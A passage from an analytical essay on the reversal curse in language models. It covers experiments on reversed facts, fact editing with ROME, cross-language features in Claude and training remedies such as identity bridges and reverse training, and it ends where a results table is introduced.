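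The questions also differ in difficulty. Most celebrities' parents are obscure, and a parent's name may belong to many other people. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it to avoid giving out information about private individuals, which could have made it decline to answer. To check this last possibility, Berglund and colleagues tested the original Llama models, which had no such training, and found that these models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The researchers still call their conclusions tentative, since they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained. They guess that few texts mention the parent before the child.

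*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) brings out a further complication, which is that a question can reverse the order of the names, the relation between them, or both. If a model has learned that A is the father of B, "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation but reverses the order. "Who is the son of A?" keeps the order but requires the model to understand that "son" is the inverse of "father" (when B is male). A model might fail at either. If it has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, asking who his mother is changes neither the order nor the relation, but asking who Pfeiffer's son is changes both. The experiment with invented celebrities separates the two better. "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" can be reversed without a new relation, so the failure there has to come from the order.

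### What Marcus infers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, took the result as confirmation of an argument he made in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The rule that if *x* is *y* then *y* is *x* holds whatever *x* and *y* are. A program with explicit variables can contain this rule once and apply it to any pair of names, including new ones. In Marcus's view, language models have no explicit variables or operations over them. Instead, they generalise from examples, which can't cover every case, and they fail on cases too far from those in their training. He argues that a model's training text must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships, yet the model still doesn't learn the rule.

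He also says that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" anticipated the result. He calls models "pointillistic", meaning that their answers depend on the exact details of the question and on what happened to be in their training text. He answers the objection that people sometimes struggle to retrieve facts too by saying that nobody would accept a calculator that was slow and inaccurate on awkward numbers just because a person would be. He thinks the field needs new ideas, perhaps systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation.

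Marcus gives this one failure a great deal of weight, and he defends that with a comparison to mathematics. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 fit the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 disproves it, however many other odd numbers are prime. He complains that people who study neural networks are too impressed by successes and pay too little attention to failures.

The comparison is sound, but it only works against universal claims. Berglund and colleagues' result refutes the claim that a model trained on "A is B" always learns "B is A". Marcus's claim that these networks can't apply a rule to names outside their training is also universal, so a clear success would count against it in the same way, and Berglund and colleagues report one in their paper. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with three worked examples and a statement about an invented celebrity, so the model could not have memorised the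 answer, and asked it to reverse the statement. The three larger models were right 100% of the time in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 96.67% in the other.

Owain Evans, who led the research, pointed out this success to Marcus, who describes it as matching a template and objects that a user shouldn't have to supply the fact to get the answer. That is a fair complaint about usefulness, but a template that accepts any name in its slots does much of what a variable does, so the success is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has nothing like a variable. The success does have limits. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, tended towards the wrong name on father–son facts even when the fact was in the text.

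The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt but did not do so for facts it had learned in training. That failure doesn't point specifically to a lack of symbols, since a printed telephone directory consists entirely of symbols and is still nearly useless for finding out whose number you have. The weaker conclusion is still serious because the failure resembles the isolation that Stich attributed to subdoxastic states, in that the model has the fact and can perform the inference but doesn't apply the inference to the fact.

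*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) makes a similar but more specific conjecture, that a model represents the same thing differently depending on whether it is the subject of a sentence or what the model has to predict, and that its representations of different things are entangled. The paper presents models that largely avoided the reversal curse, but one design assumes that every name stands for a different thing. The paper acknowledges that this assumption would hinder learning wherever synonyms exist, so such a model might reverse facts about Guetta well but be worse at recognising him as Jack Back.

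### When the right answer is among the options

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that models can answer many reversed questions when they only have to choose from a list of answers. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, on facts about celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. They then asked for names and descriptions in open questions and in multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B, and the other five models showed the same pattern. The scores for open questions measure how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the response. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

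| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

Models show the reversal curse on the open questions. But a model that had learned facts with the name first, and could almost never produce the name from the description, chose the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to the claim that models can't understand that A and B in their training text are equivalent. They think the models mainly have trouble recalling facts backwards.

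The counterexample is weaker than it looks because the options contain the names. A model with only a one-way link from names to descriptions could recall the description of each of the four names and choose the name whose description matches the question, without ever having to recall a name from a description. Lin and colleagues' own evidence suggests that something like this happens. When they told four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 82% to 97% of cases, even though the question had given the description.

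The description-first results are much harder to explain by one-way links alone. After description-first training, Llama 3 8B scored 86.1 on open questions, which shows that it had a working link from descriptions to names. Adding four options should have made the same questions easier, but the model did little better than guessing. Llama 2 13B correctly answered "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked without options who composed "Abyssal Melodies". Given four names including Hawthorne's, it chose Leona Hargrove. When told to recall a fact first, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

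Lin and colleagues' explanation is that models tend to start from names whatever the question is, which they call a "thinking bias". A model that learned a fact with the description first has nothing stored under the name, so starting from the name doesn't retrieve the fact. They suspect that models learn this habit from ordinary text. In a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, the name was the subject in 76.9%. They describe this as preliminary, and confirming it would require control over a model's original training. The bias appeared in two Llama models with 70 billion weights, and training for twenty passes through the data instead of three did not remove it.

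Lin and colleagues' experiments partly support the one-way view, since order in training still determines what these models can produce unaided. But a model that has learned a link in the right direction can still answer incorrectly, because the form of the question can lead it to start from the wrong end of the link.

### Real facts in newer models

No research paper appears to have repeated the celebrity test on models from 2025 or 2026, and *Comprehension Without Competence* still cited the GPT-4 figures in 2025. The closest to a new measurement is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

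They count a question as direct if its answer comes later in the Wikipedia passage than the thing it asks about, and as reverse if it comes earlier. One passage states that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with them. To get credit for a direction, a model had to be correct on more than half of its gradable attempts under each of two wordings of the question. To exclude facts that a model had never stored, the main comparison covers only those it could supply when shown the preceding part of the passage.

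Without reasoning before it answered, GPT-5 got 82.9% of these facts right in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. Reasoning first raised GPT-5's score by 12 percentage points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. The paper reports that reasoning narrowed the gap in nine of the thirteen models, but it lists five exceptions, which would leave eight. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the four Gemma 3 models. The Gemma models have no special training in reasoning and were only instructed to think step by step.

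The 9-point gap is far smaller than the one in the celebrity test, but this doesn't measure how much models have improved. The celebrity test used obscure parents and kept only pairs that GPT-4 got right in one direction. Calderon and colleagues' reverse questions often include extra clues, because each needs a single correct answer. For example, a question about a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival also names the director, since many films could have premiered there. Using only facts that passed the test for stored facts could have favoured direct questions, which have the same answers as that test, but reverse questions remained substantially harder when Calderon and colleagues dropped this restriction.

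In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have a two-way association but fail to recall it in one direction. As in Lin and colleagues' test, though, the options include the answer, so a model could start from each option and use the association in the forward direction.

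Reasoning may help in a similar way, if a model lists candidate bands and checks what it has stored about each. Calderon and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to better recall of stored facts, but did not test whether models search through candidates this way. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning lets models correctly answer simple factual questions that they could otherwise hardly ever get right. However, a model that makes up facts while reasoning is more likely to end with a wrong answer.

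The original effect still appears when the facts are new to the model. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) randomly matched real-life names into 100 pairs for each of two relations, husband–wife and parent–child, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on them. When the model was trained in only one direction, its accuracy in the other stayed at zero.

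This result is compatible with the small gap on Wikipedia facts. Berglund and colleagues had already suggested that large training collections may mask the reversal curse because they repeat useful facts many times in different orders. So GPT-5 may answer in both directions because it learned both. But the fine-tuning test used a much smaller model, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle a fact that appeared in its training data in only one order.

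## The view that models form shared concepts behind different wordings

The reversal curse concerns the order in which a model learned a fact. A model could recall a fact only in that order and still have a single internal state for the Eiffel Tower that it uses in the same way in every sentence about the tower. Budding makes the most detailed philosophical case that language models form such states. She argues that they can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which requires a common internal cause for a system's responses to inputs that share a meaning. Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not have such knowledge.

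### Budding's argument

Budding keeps Davies's demands for semantic description and causal systematicity. Language models easily meet the first, because their inputs and outputs are words.

Budding weakens Davies's third condition, syntactic structure. She requires only that the model place inputs with the same meaning near each other in its vector space, not that they all share an identical property. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that act as coordinates. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. According to the distributional hypothesis, which linguists put forward in the 1950s, such words also tend to have similar meanings. Similar vectors lead to similar processing, which Budding thinks is enough to replace Davies's shared property.

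Nearness alone is a weak condition. "Paris" and "Berlin" also occur in similar contexts, yet a model has to distinguish them to represent either city correctly. Budding also gives much of the credit to the embedding layer, the first step, which turns tokens into vectors. In GPT-style models, this step doesn't use the surrounding words, so "Jack" starts with the same vector in "Jack Back" as in "Jack Nicholson". The model can therefore bring "Jack Back" close to "David Guetta" only in later layers, after it has combined the parts of each name. Budding does cite studies of vectors from later layers, so her condition could still be met there.

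Her case for a common cause therefore rests on experiments that alter a model's internal processes to see whether all the answers that depend on a fact change together. She finds this pattern in the results of a fact-editing method published in 2022.

### How ROME edits a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion weights and are small and old by current standards. Both models process text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately.

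To find out which of these steps matter for a fact, the researchers ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". First, they recorded all the intermediate vectors in a normal run. Then they added random noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle", so that the model lost information about the subject and "Seattle" became less probable. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one recorded vector at a time, to measure how much of the lost probability each one recovered.

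In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the expected answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. At that position, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers work much like a lookup table. When the model reaches the end of "Space Needle", an MLP receives a vector that identifies the subject (the key) and outputs a vector that carries what the model has stored about it (the value). Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

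Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes what one key retrieves. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first compute its key, *k*, by averaging over short random texts that end in its name. They then search for a value, *v*, that makes "Paris" the likely answer but barely changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The MLP's last step multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, and ROME replaces this matrix with

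W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the keys that the MLP produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The new matrix turns *k* into exactly *v* while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

The formula also determines what happens to every other expression. If an expression produces the key *q*, its output changes by *s*(v − Wk), where

s = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k

This fraction is 1 if *q* equals *k*, and 0 if they have no overlap as measured by C. An edit to "David Guetta" would therefore affect "Jack Back" only to the extent that the two names already produce similar keys in that layer, which is why an edit can test for a common cause.

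### What the edits changed

The researchers tested ROME on false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with a fellow physician and that he invented the first vaccine. It placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy both before and after the edit.

The table gives results for GPT-J. The first two columns show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the old answer remained more probable for other subjects where it is true.

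| GPT-J | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes to the weights | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The fine-tuned model shows why it isn't enough for an edit to spread to paraphrases. It gave the new answer for almost every paraphrase, but also for most subjects that should have kept the old one. Limiting the changes protected those subjects, but then more than half of the paraphrases kept the old answer. ROME largely avoided both problems, and in GPT-2 XL it gave the new answer for 96.4% of paraphrases. Meng and colleagues found that it worked best on middle layers at the end of the subject's name. When they edited attention in the late layers instead, the model repeated the new statement but didn't apply it more widely.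 On the project's website, they distinguish knowing a fact from "uttering words by rote" because knowledge generalises across contexts.

The scores are somewhat generous, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's most probable answer. In both models, the edit carried over to paraphrases, but less strongly. In GPT-J, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 99.4 percentage points on the edited sentence and 74.1 points on paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, the differences were 97.9 and 62.7 points.

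A bigger limitation for Budding's purposes is that the paraphrases keep the subject's name. These models process text from left to right, so words after "Pierre Curie" can't affect the vector at the end of the name, and any two sentences that begin with "Pierre Curie" must produce the same key. The later layers still had to extract the new profession from the same value under different phrasings of the question, so the result shows causal systematicity relative to the name "Pierre Curie". It doesn't yet show causal systematicity when the wording refers to him in other ways.

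### Finding a common cause or inserting one

Budding also requires the edited mechanism to be the one the model was already using. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) casts doubt on this. In GPT-J, the correlation between how strongly restoring vectors linked a fact to a layer and how well edits to that layer worked was close to zero. The two should correlate if restoration reveals where the model stores a fact. Restoration placed a substantial share of facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet edits to those layers still worked.

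Hase and colleagues suspected that inserting a new fact might be the wrong task for the comparison, so they tried tasks closer to the restoration experiment, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing one the model already had. The location of the fact was still a very poor predictor of where an edit would succeed.

So a successful edit may install a new common cause instead of revealing an old one. Budding takes this finding to mean that the restoration method may not reliably locate common causes, which may be spread over several layers. The problem seems greater than that, because her argument uses the effects of the edit as evidence about the unedited model. Part of her argument still holds, because a new value can change the answers to many phrasings only if the model already sends them all through the point where the researchers inserted it. ROME is therefore fair evidence that GPT-J has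 a common route for sentences about the same name, but weaker evidence that it stored the original fact in one place.

Budding herself calls the evidence preliminary. She notes that GPT-J is an early model, and that networks with distributed representations often use the same units for unrelated purposes, so an edit may affect more than its target.

### Aliases, inverses and consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how far edits spread beyond paraphrases. In one example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the musician Prince's siblings. The model should then also name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson, Prince's full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. It should name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and include Carminowe's profession when listing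 the professions of Prince's siblings. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

The benchmark contains true facts that had recently entered the database Wikidata, and false facts about randomly chosen subjects and about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact itself, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. These are the average scores for GPT-J after editing with ROME, in per cent:

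| Test | Recent facts | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases of the subject | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Logical implications, including inverses | 15.2 | 53.8 | 5.5 |
| Combination with facts about the new answer | 29.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Combination with facts that lead to the subject | 50.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject preserved | 60.0 | 39.4 | 22.3 |

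Aliases, which the paraphrase test leaves out, scored at least 86.8% for every model and editing method tested. Under ROME's formula, if an edit made to the main name strongly affects an alias, the two names produce similar keys. This supports the idea that the models had a common state for the thing itself and not just for one of its names.

But the selection of questions favours this result, because Cohen and colleagues left out any question about a fact the model didn't know under the alias before the edit. They would have excluded Jack Back's occupation for Pythia-12B, which called him an actor. The test therefore shows that an edit spreads to aliases under which the model already knew the subject, but gives little indication of how many aliases those are. Some aliases also contain the main name, as "Prince Rogers Nelson" contains "Prince".

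The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. Before the edits, GPT-J correctly answered all of these unrelated questions about the same subjects, but afterwards it got 40% wrong for recent facts and almost 78% wrong for popular subjects. An edit that pushes a model towards a new answer whenever Prince comes up would do well on aliases without being precise. Meng and colleagues' test didn't detect this because it only checked the same property in other subjects. ROME seems to alter something closer to the model's whole entry for a subject than a single fact about it.

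### Does partial spread count against tacit knowledge?

Davies's condition applies relative to a pattern of meaning, so when an edit doesn't change the answers to related questions, this counts against tacit knowledge only if those questions belong to the pattern. Paraphrases and aliases clearly do. So do inverses of a symmetric relation, since "Carminowe is Prince's sibling" and "Prince is Carminowe's sibling" are equivalent. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, and that changing it in both takes two edits. The low scores for logical implications are consistent with this, although that test also includes inferences that go beyond equivalence, such as working out someone's new siblings after an edit changes who their mother is.

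To name the profession of Prince's new sibling, the model must combine the edited fact with another one. Davies did not require tacit knowledge to support such combinations, and Gareth Evans and Stich expected tacit states to serve a narrow range of purposes. A fact that determines the model's answers across several phrasings and familiar names, but rarely combines with other facts, resembles such a state more than a belief. The partial spread of an edit therefore gives some support to attributing tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, at least for familiar names, and counts against attributing anything as flexible as a belief.

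Failures after ROME edits can't show how well connected a model's own facts are, because ROME may be too crude a tool, and facts learned in the ordinary way may be better connected. Two of Cohen and colleagues' results support this objection. In 200 failures from each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA 7B, the model still gave its old answer only 20.5% to 27% of the time. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer, wrote unrelated text or avoided answering, so the edits were reaching related facts and damaging them. Cohen and colleagues also stated the new fact in LLaMA's prompt instead of editing it in. The model then got 57% to 71% of the logical implications right, compared with 17% to 54% after ROME edits, so it was capable of many of these inferences.

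### Shared features across languages

Experiments can avoid part of this problem by altering states that a model already uses instead of writing new facts into its weights. The best-known examples come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. It begins with a "replacement model" that imitates the original but replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component. This component breaks the model's activity down into features. Researchers can match many of these features to a meaning because they are active on texts about a certain subject. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the answer. Because the replacement model is an approximation, researchers check the graph by suppressing or activating features to see whether the output changes as expected.

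In 2025, Anthropic used the method to test whether Claude has a separate system for each language. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, including English, French and Chinese, and found that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also reports swapping features to check that they affected the answer. According to ht0324's review, the swaps replaced oppositeness with synonymy, "small" with "hot", and one language with another. All three kinds of swap worked. Replacing "small" with "hot" makes the model compute the opposite of "hot", while the task and the language stay the same. This comes closer to what Davies asked for than ROME does, because the state was already in the model, it serves several languages, and changing it changes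 the answer.

Models share only some of their features across languages. Language-specific features are mostly near the input and output, where the model reads and produces particular words, and more abstract features are mostly in the middle layers. Models trained from scratch on different mixtures of languages show a similar arrangement, with nearly identical representations across languages and language-specific processing in the later layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than smaller models did.

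ht0324 mentions that an intervention could require about four times a feature's usual activation. If the features that the researchers identified were the whole cause of the answer, such a large boost probably wouldn't be necessary, so other parts of the model may have been supporting the original answer.

The paper also gives an example within one language, in which describing a condition activates some of the same features as naming it. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asks which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt never names preeclampsia, but it activated several features that represent the condition, including some that usually respond most strongly to the word itself. When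 the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that the model had also represented as possible diagnoses.

This is a single case, and the researchers stress that their diagram shows only part of the processing. It is still good evidence that a model does more than continue familiar strings of words, because the description and the word "preeclampsia" share no words. But medical texts often link preeclampsia to its symptoms, as bilingual texts and dictionaries link "small" to "petit". The examples show that models can form a shared state when their training gives them many chances to do so, and a rarely used pseudonym such as Jack Back gives them far fewer.

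The length of the prompt also seems to matter. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared the features active on English texts with those active on their French translations. Their measure divides the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. For example, if each version activates 60 features and they share 40, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Longer texts had higher scores.

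That could have been an artefact, since some features respond to a word's position in the text or are active because the method is imperfect. To test this, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs with the last sentences, which are about the same length on average. The last sentences usually had more features in common. When they paired unrelated paragraphs instead, the last sentences had fewer features in common than the first. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of a text's meaning as it reads, and that this representation depends less and less on the language.

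Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. If it holds up, a short question such as "What is Jack Back's occupation?" is a hard case for a shared representation, because the model has only a few words from which to identify the person.

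## The view that the training signal causes the failure

The reversal curse may have a simpler cause than a lack of variables or shared concepts. When Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on name-first facts, training made the description more probable after the name, but it never made the name more probable after the description, because the description never came first. GPT-3 may therefore have failed in reverse only because it was never trained to make that prediction. If so, a network of the same kind could succeed with different training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) describes itself as the first attempt to trace part of the problem to the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes.

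### What next-token prediction leaves out

Next-token prediction splits the probability of a text into a chain of smaller predictions. For a text that consists of A and then B, the chain is

p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B | A)

where p(B | A) is the probability of B given A. The opposite split, p(B) × p(A | B), must give the same result. Someone who knew p(A), p(B) and p(B | A) could therefore work out p(A | B). But a language model doesn't calculate its answer to a prompt containing B in this way. It runs B through its weights, which left-to-right training has adjusted only to get p(A) and p(B | A) right.

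*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) extends this point to longer texts. A factorization is one way of splitting a text's probability into successive predictions. A text of D tokens has D! factorizations, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens, so even ten tokens have more than 3.6 million. A model has the factorization curse if predicting the tokens in some other order gives the text a different probability than predicting them in the training order. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every real model because even a slight difference counts, so the important question is how large the difference is.

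The definition is still useful because it covers more than pairs of names. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a list of soccer players in which each name comes before the player's statistics. A model could memorise the whole list and still invent an answer when a user asks which players have a certain nationality and position.

Reverse prediction can stay at chance even in a very small model. Suppose the model stores one number for each ordered pair of tokens, measuring how strongly the first supports the second as the next token. Training on "A B" raises the number for B after A and lowers the numbers for every other token after A. The numbers for what follows B don't change, because B is never the input to a prediction. If those numbers all start at zero, the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens, however close the probability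 of B after A gets to 100%.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves this for texts of two tokens. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already proved a similar result for a one-layer model and facts of three tokens. In its experiments, the reversal curse also appeared when the token vectors were much shorter than the proof assumes.

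Larger networks use the same weights for many predictions instead of keeping a separate number for each pair, so training on one prediction can improve another. This didn't happen for GPT-3 with the invented celebrities, but it might with different training text.

### The identity bridge with two couples

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* tries to produce such a side effect with sentences that contain no new facts, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The paper calls these sentences an identity bridge and proves that they enable a one-layer model to reverse facts. For example, suppose the training text says that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan, and the test is to name Bob's wife.

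The model receives a name *s* and a relation *r*, and gives every possible answer a score (a "logit"):

scores(s, r) = ½ W z_s + ½ W z_r

Here z_s and z_r are the vectors for the name and the relation, and W is a matrix of trained weights. Each name has its own coordinate, so W z_s is the column of W that lists how strongly that name supports each answer. Bob's score as Alice's husband is half the number stored for Alice and Bob plus half that stored for "husband" and Bob. The margin is the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's score.

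Many matrices would give both training facts a positive margin. Under the paper's conditions, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, tends towards the matrix that reaches a given margin with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimising it tends to produce matrices that consist of few independent patterns.

Four numbers describe the part of W that distinguishes one couple from the other. Each measures how much more strongly a name supports an answer from its own couple than the same kind of answer from the other couple.

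| | Given a wife's name | Given a husband's name |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the right wife | f | g |
| Support for the right husband | l | m |

The facts about husbands go into *l*, and the reversed facts would go into *g*. The other two numbers link each name to itself. The nuclear norm of this part is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

Training on the husband facts requires *l* to be at least 1 (leaving out the factor of ½) but does not constrain *f*, *m* or *g*. With *l* at 1 and *f* and *m* at 0, the formula simplifies to 1 + |g|, which is smallest when *g* is 0. Alice and Carol then get the same score as candidates for Bob's wife, so the reverse margin is zero. The paper proves that this happens with two or more couples, provided that the minimisation has a single solution.

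The identity sentences require *f* and *m* to be at least 1 as well. With all three at 1, the formula gives √5, or about 2.24, if *g* is 0, but only 2 if *g* is 1. It now costs less to store the reversed facts than to leave them out, because four equal numbers form a single pattern. Other parts of W pull *g* below 1, but the paper proves that it stays positive. For two couples, the minimum is at about 0.44. Solving the whole problem for two couples gives these scores for Bob's wife, again without the factor of ½:

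| Answer | Husband facts only | With identity sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Carol | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Bob | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Dan | −0.17 | −1.14 |

The paper also trained a one-layer model on ten pairs. The weights matched the theory, and the model reversed all the facts when its training included identity sentences.

These results depend on an assumption about the word "wife", which does not occur in the training text. The paper makes its vector the negative of the vector for "husband" and gives "name" a vector of zeros. A question about a wife therefore subtracts whatever a question about a husband adds, which raises the scores of both women and lowers those of both men. If "wife" had an unrelated, untrained vector instead, it would add nothing to any score. Bob would then score highest, at 0.86, and Alice would score −0.14. The model would output Bob as his own wife,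 even though the identity sentences would still have linked him more closely to Alice than to Carol.

The paper supports the assumption with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The assumption is reasonable for "husband" and "wife", which appear many times in any large training collection. But it implies that the model has already learned how the two relations are connected and lacks only the individual reversed facts.

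The assumption also fails for aliases. "Is another name for" is its own inverse, so its vector must equal its own opposite. Only the zero vector does, and the paper assigns that vector to "name". The model therefore couldn't distinguish "Another name for David Guetta is Jack Back" from "The name of David Guetta is David Guetta". The theorem explains how a model might reverse a statement about a marriage, but not one about an alias.

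### Two training sets with the same meaning

The paper then tried identity sentences on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the 100 randomly matched pairs per relation on which ordinary fine-tuning had left reverse accuracy at zero. For the married couples, it compared two versions of the training text, shown here as statements although the originals were questions with answers:

| Direct version | Rephrased version |
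|---|---|
| The husband of Alice is Bob. | The name of Alice's husband is Bob. |
| The name of Alice is Alice. | The wife of Alice's husband is Alice. |
| The name of Bob is Bob. | The name of Bob is Bob. |

Both versions describe the same marriages, and neither includes the statement that Bob's wife is Alice. The model never learned to reverse the facts from the direct version, but the rephrased version raised its reverse accuracy to about 50% with six copies of each husband fact. Fewer copies led to lower accuracy. The result for parents and children was also about 50%.

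This is strong evidence that the reversal curse depends on the training text, because the model and the objective stayed the same. The model also failed to treat equivalent texts as equivalent, since otherwise it would have benefited equally from both versions.

The paper's explanation is that the rephrased version teaches the model that "Alice's husband" is named Bob and that his wife is Alice. The model also learns that Bob's name is Bob, and it can infer that Bob's wife is Alice. This would be out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training that are not in its prompt.

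But only the rephrased version contains the word "wife", so it also gives the model practice in answering questions about wives with women's names. The paper has no control that separates the effect of this practice from that of the proposed inference. Still, the practice alone can't explain the 50%, because picking one of the 100 wives at random would be right only 1% of the time.

Part of the remaining failure comes from the model learning to copy a name from the question. Copying gives the right answer in "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", but it also leads the model to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Almost immediately, the model gave the copied answer nearly 100% of the time. This rate fell to about 10% within the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again, reaching about 60% with the direct version. The two-couple model makes the same mistake if "wife" is not represented as the opposite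 of "husband".

The length of the names matters even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, such as "34", but about 10% for three-token names, such as "Catalina". The 50% figure was for two-token names. Many full names are longer, so the method may be of little use for real biographies without further changes. The result also depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. On the husband–wife task, reverse accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

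### Training on reversed text

A more direct remedy is to include the missing prediction in training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. If a sentence says Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the model also trains on a version that starts with Pfeiffer and ends with Cruise. The objective is still next-token prediction, and Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language that the model has to learn.

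Reversing text word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", a form no one will use when asking about her. The researchers trained models on invented names made of code words. The training text gave every fact in the forward direction and half of the facts in reverse too, and the researchers tested the models on the other half in reverse. Word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names, 16.9% for three-word names and 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text but keeping the words within each name in their normal order gave 100% accuracy at every length. Cutting the text at random and reversing the order of the segments also worked, as long as the segments could be at least as long as the names.

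The model given ordinary training scored zero on this test at every length. That result is a problem for the strongest version of the training-signal view, because the model had been trained on reverse prediction for half of the facts. Those examples could have taught it a general rule to apply to the rest, but it didn't learn one. A missing training signal explains why a model fails on a particular fact, but not why it needs a separate signal for each fact, which is close to what Marcus complains about.

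Reverse training also worked on invented celebrities. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy in the direction opposite to the original sentences. Its accuracy in the original direction stayed about the same or rose slightly.

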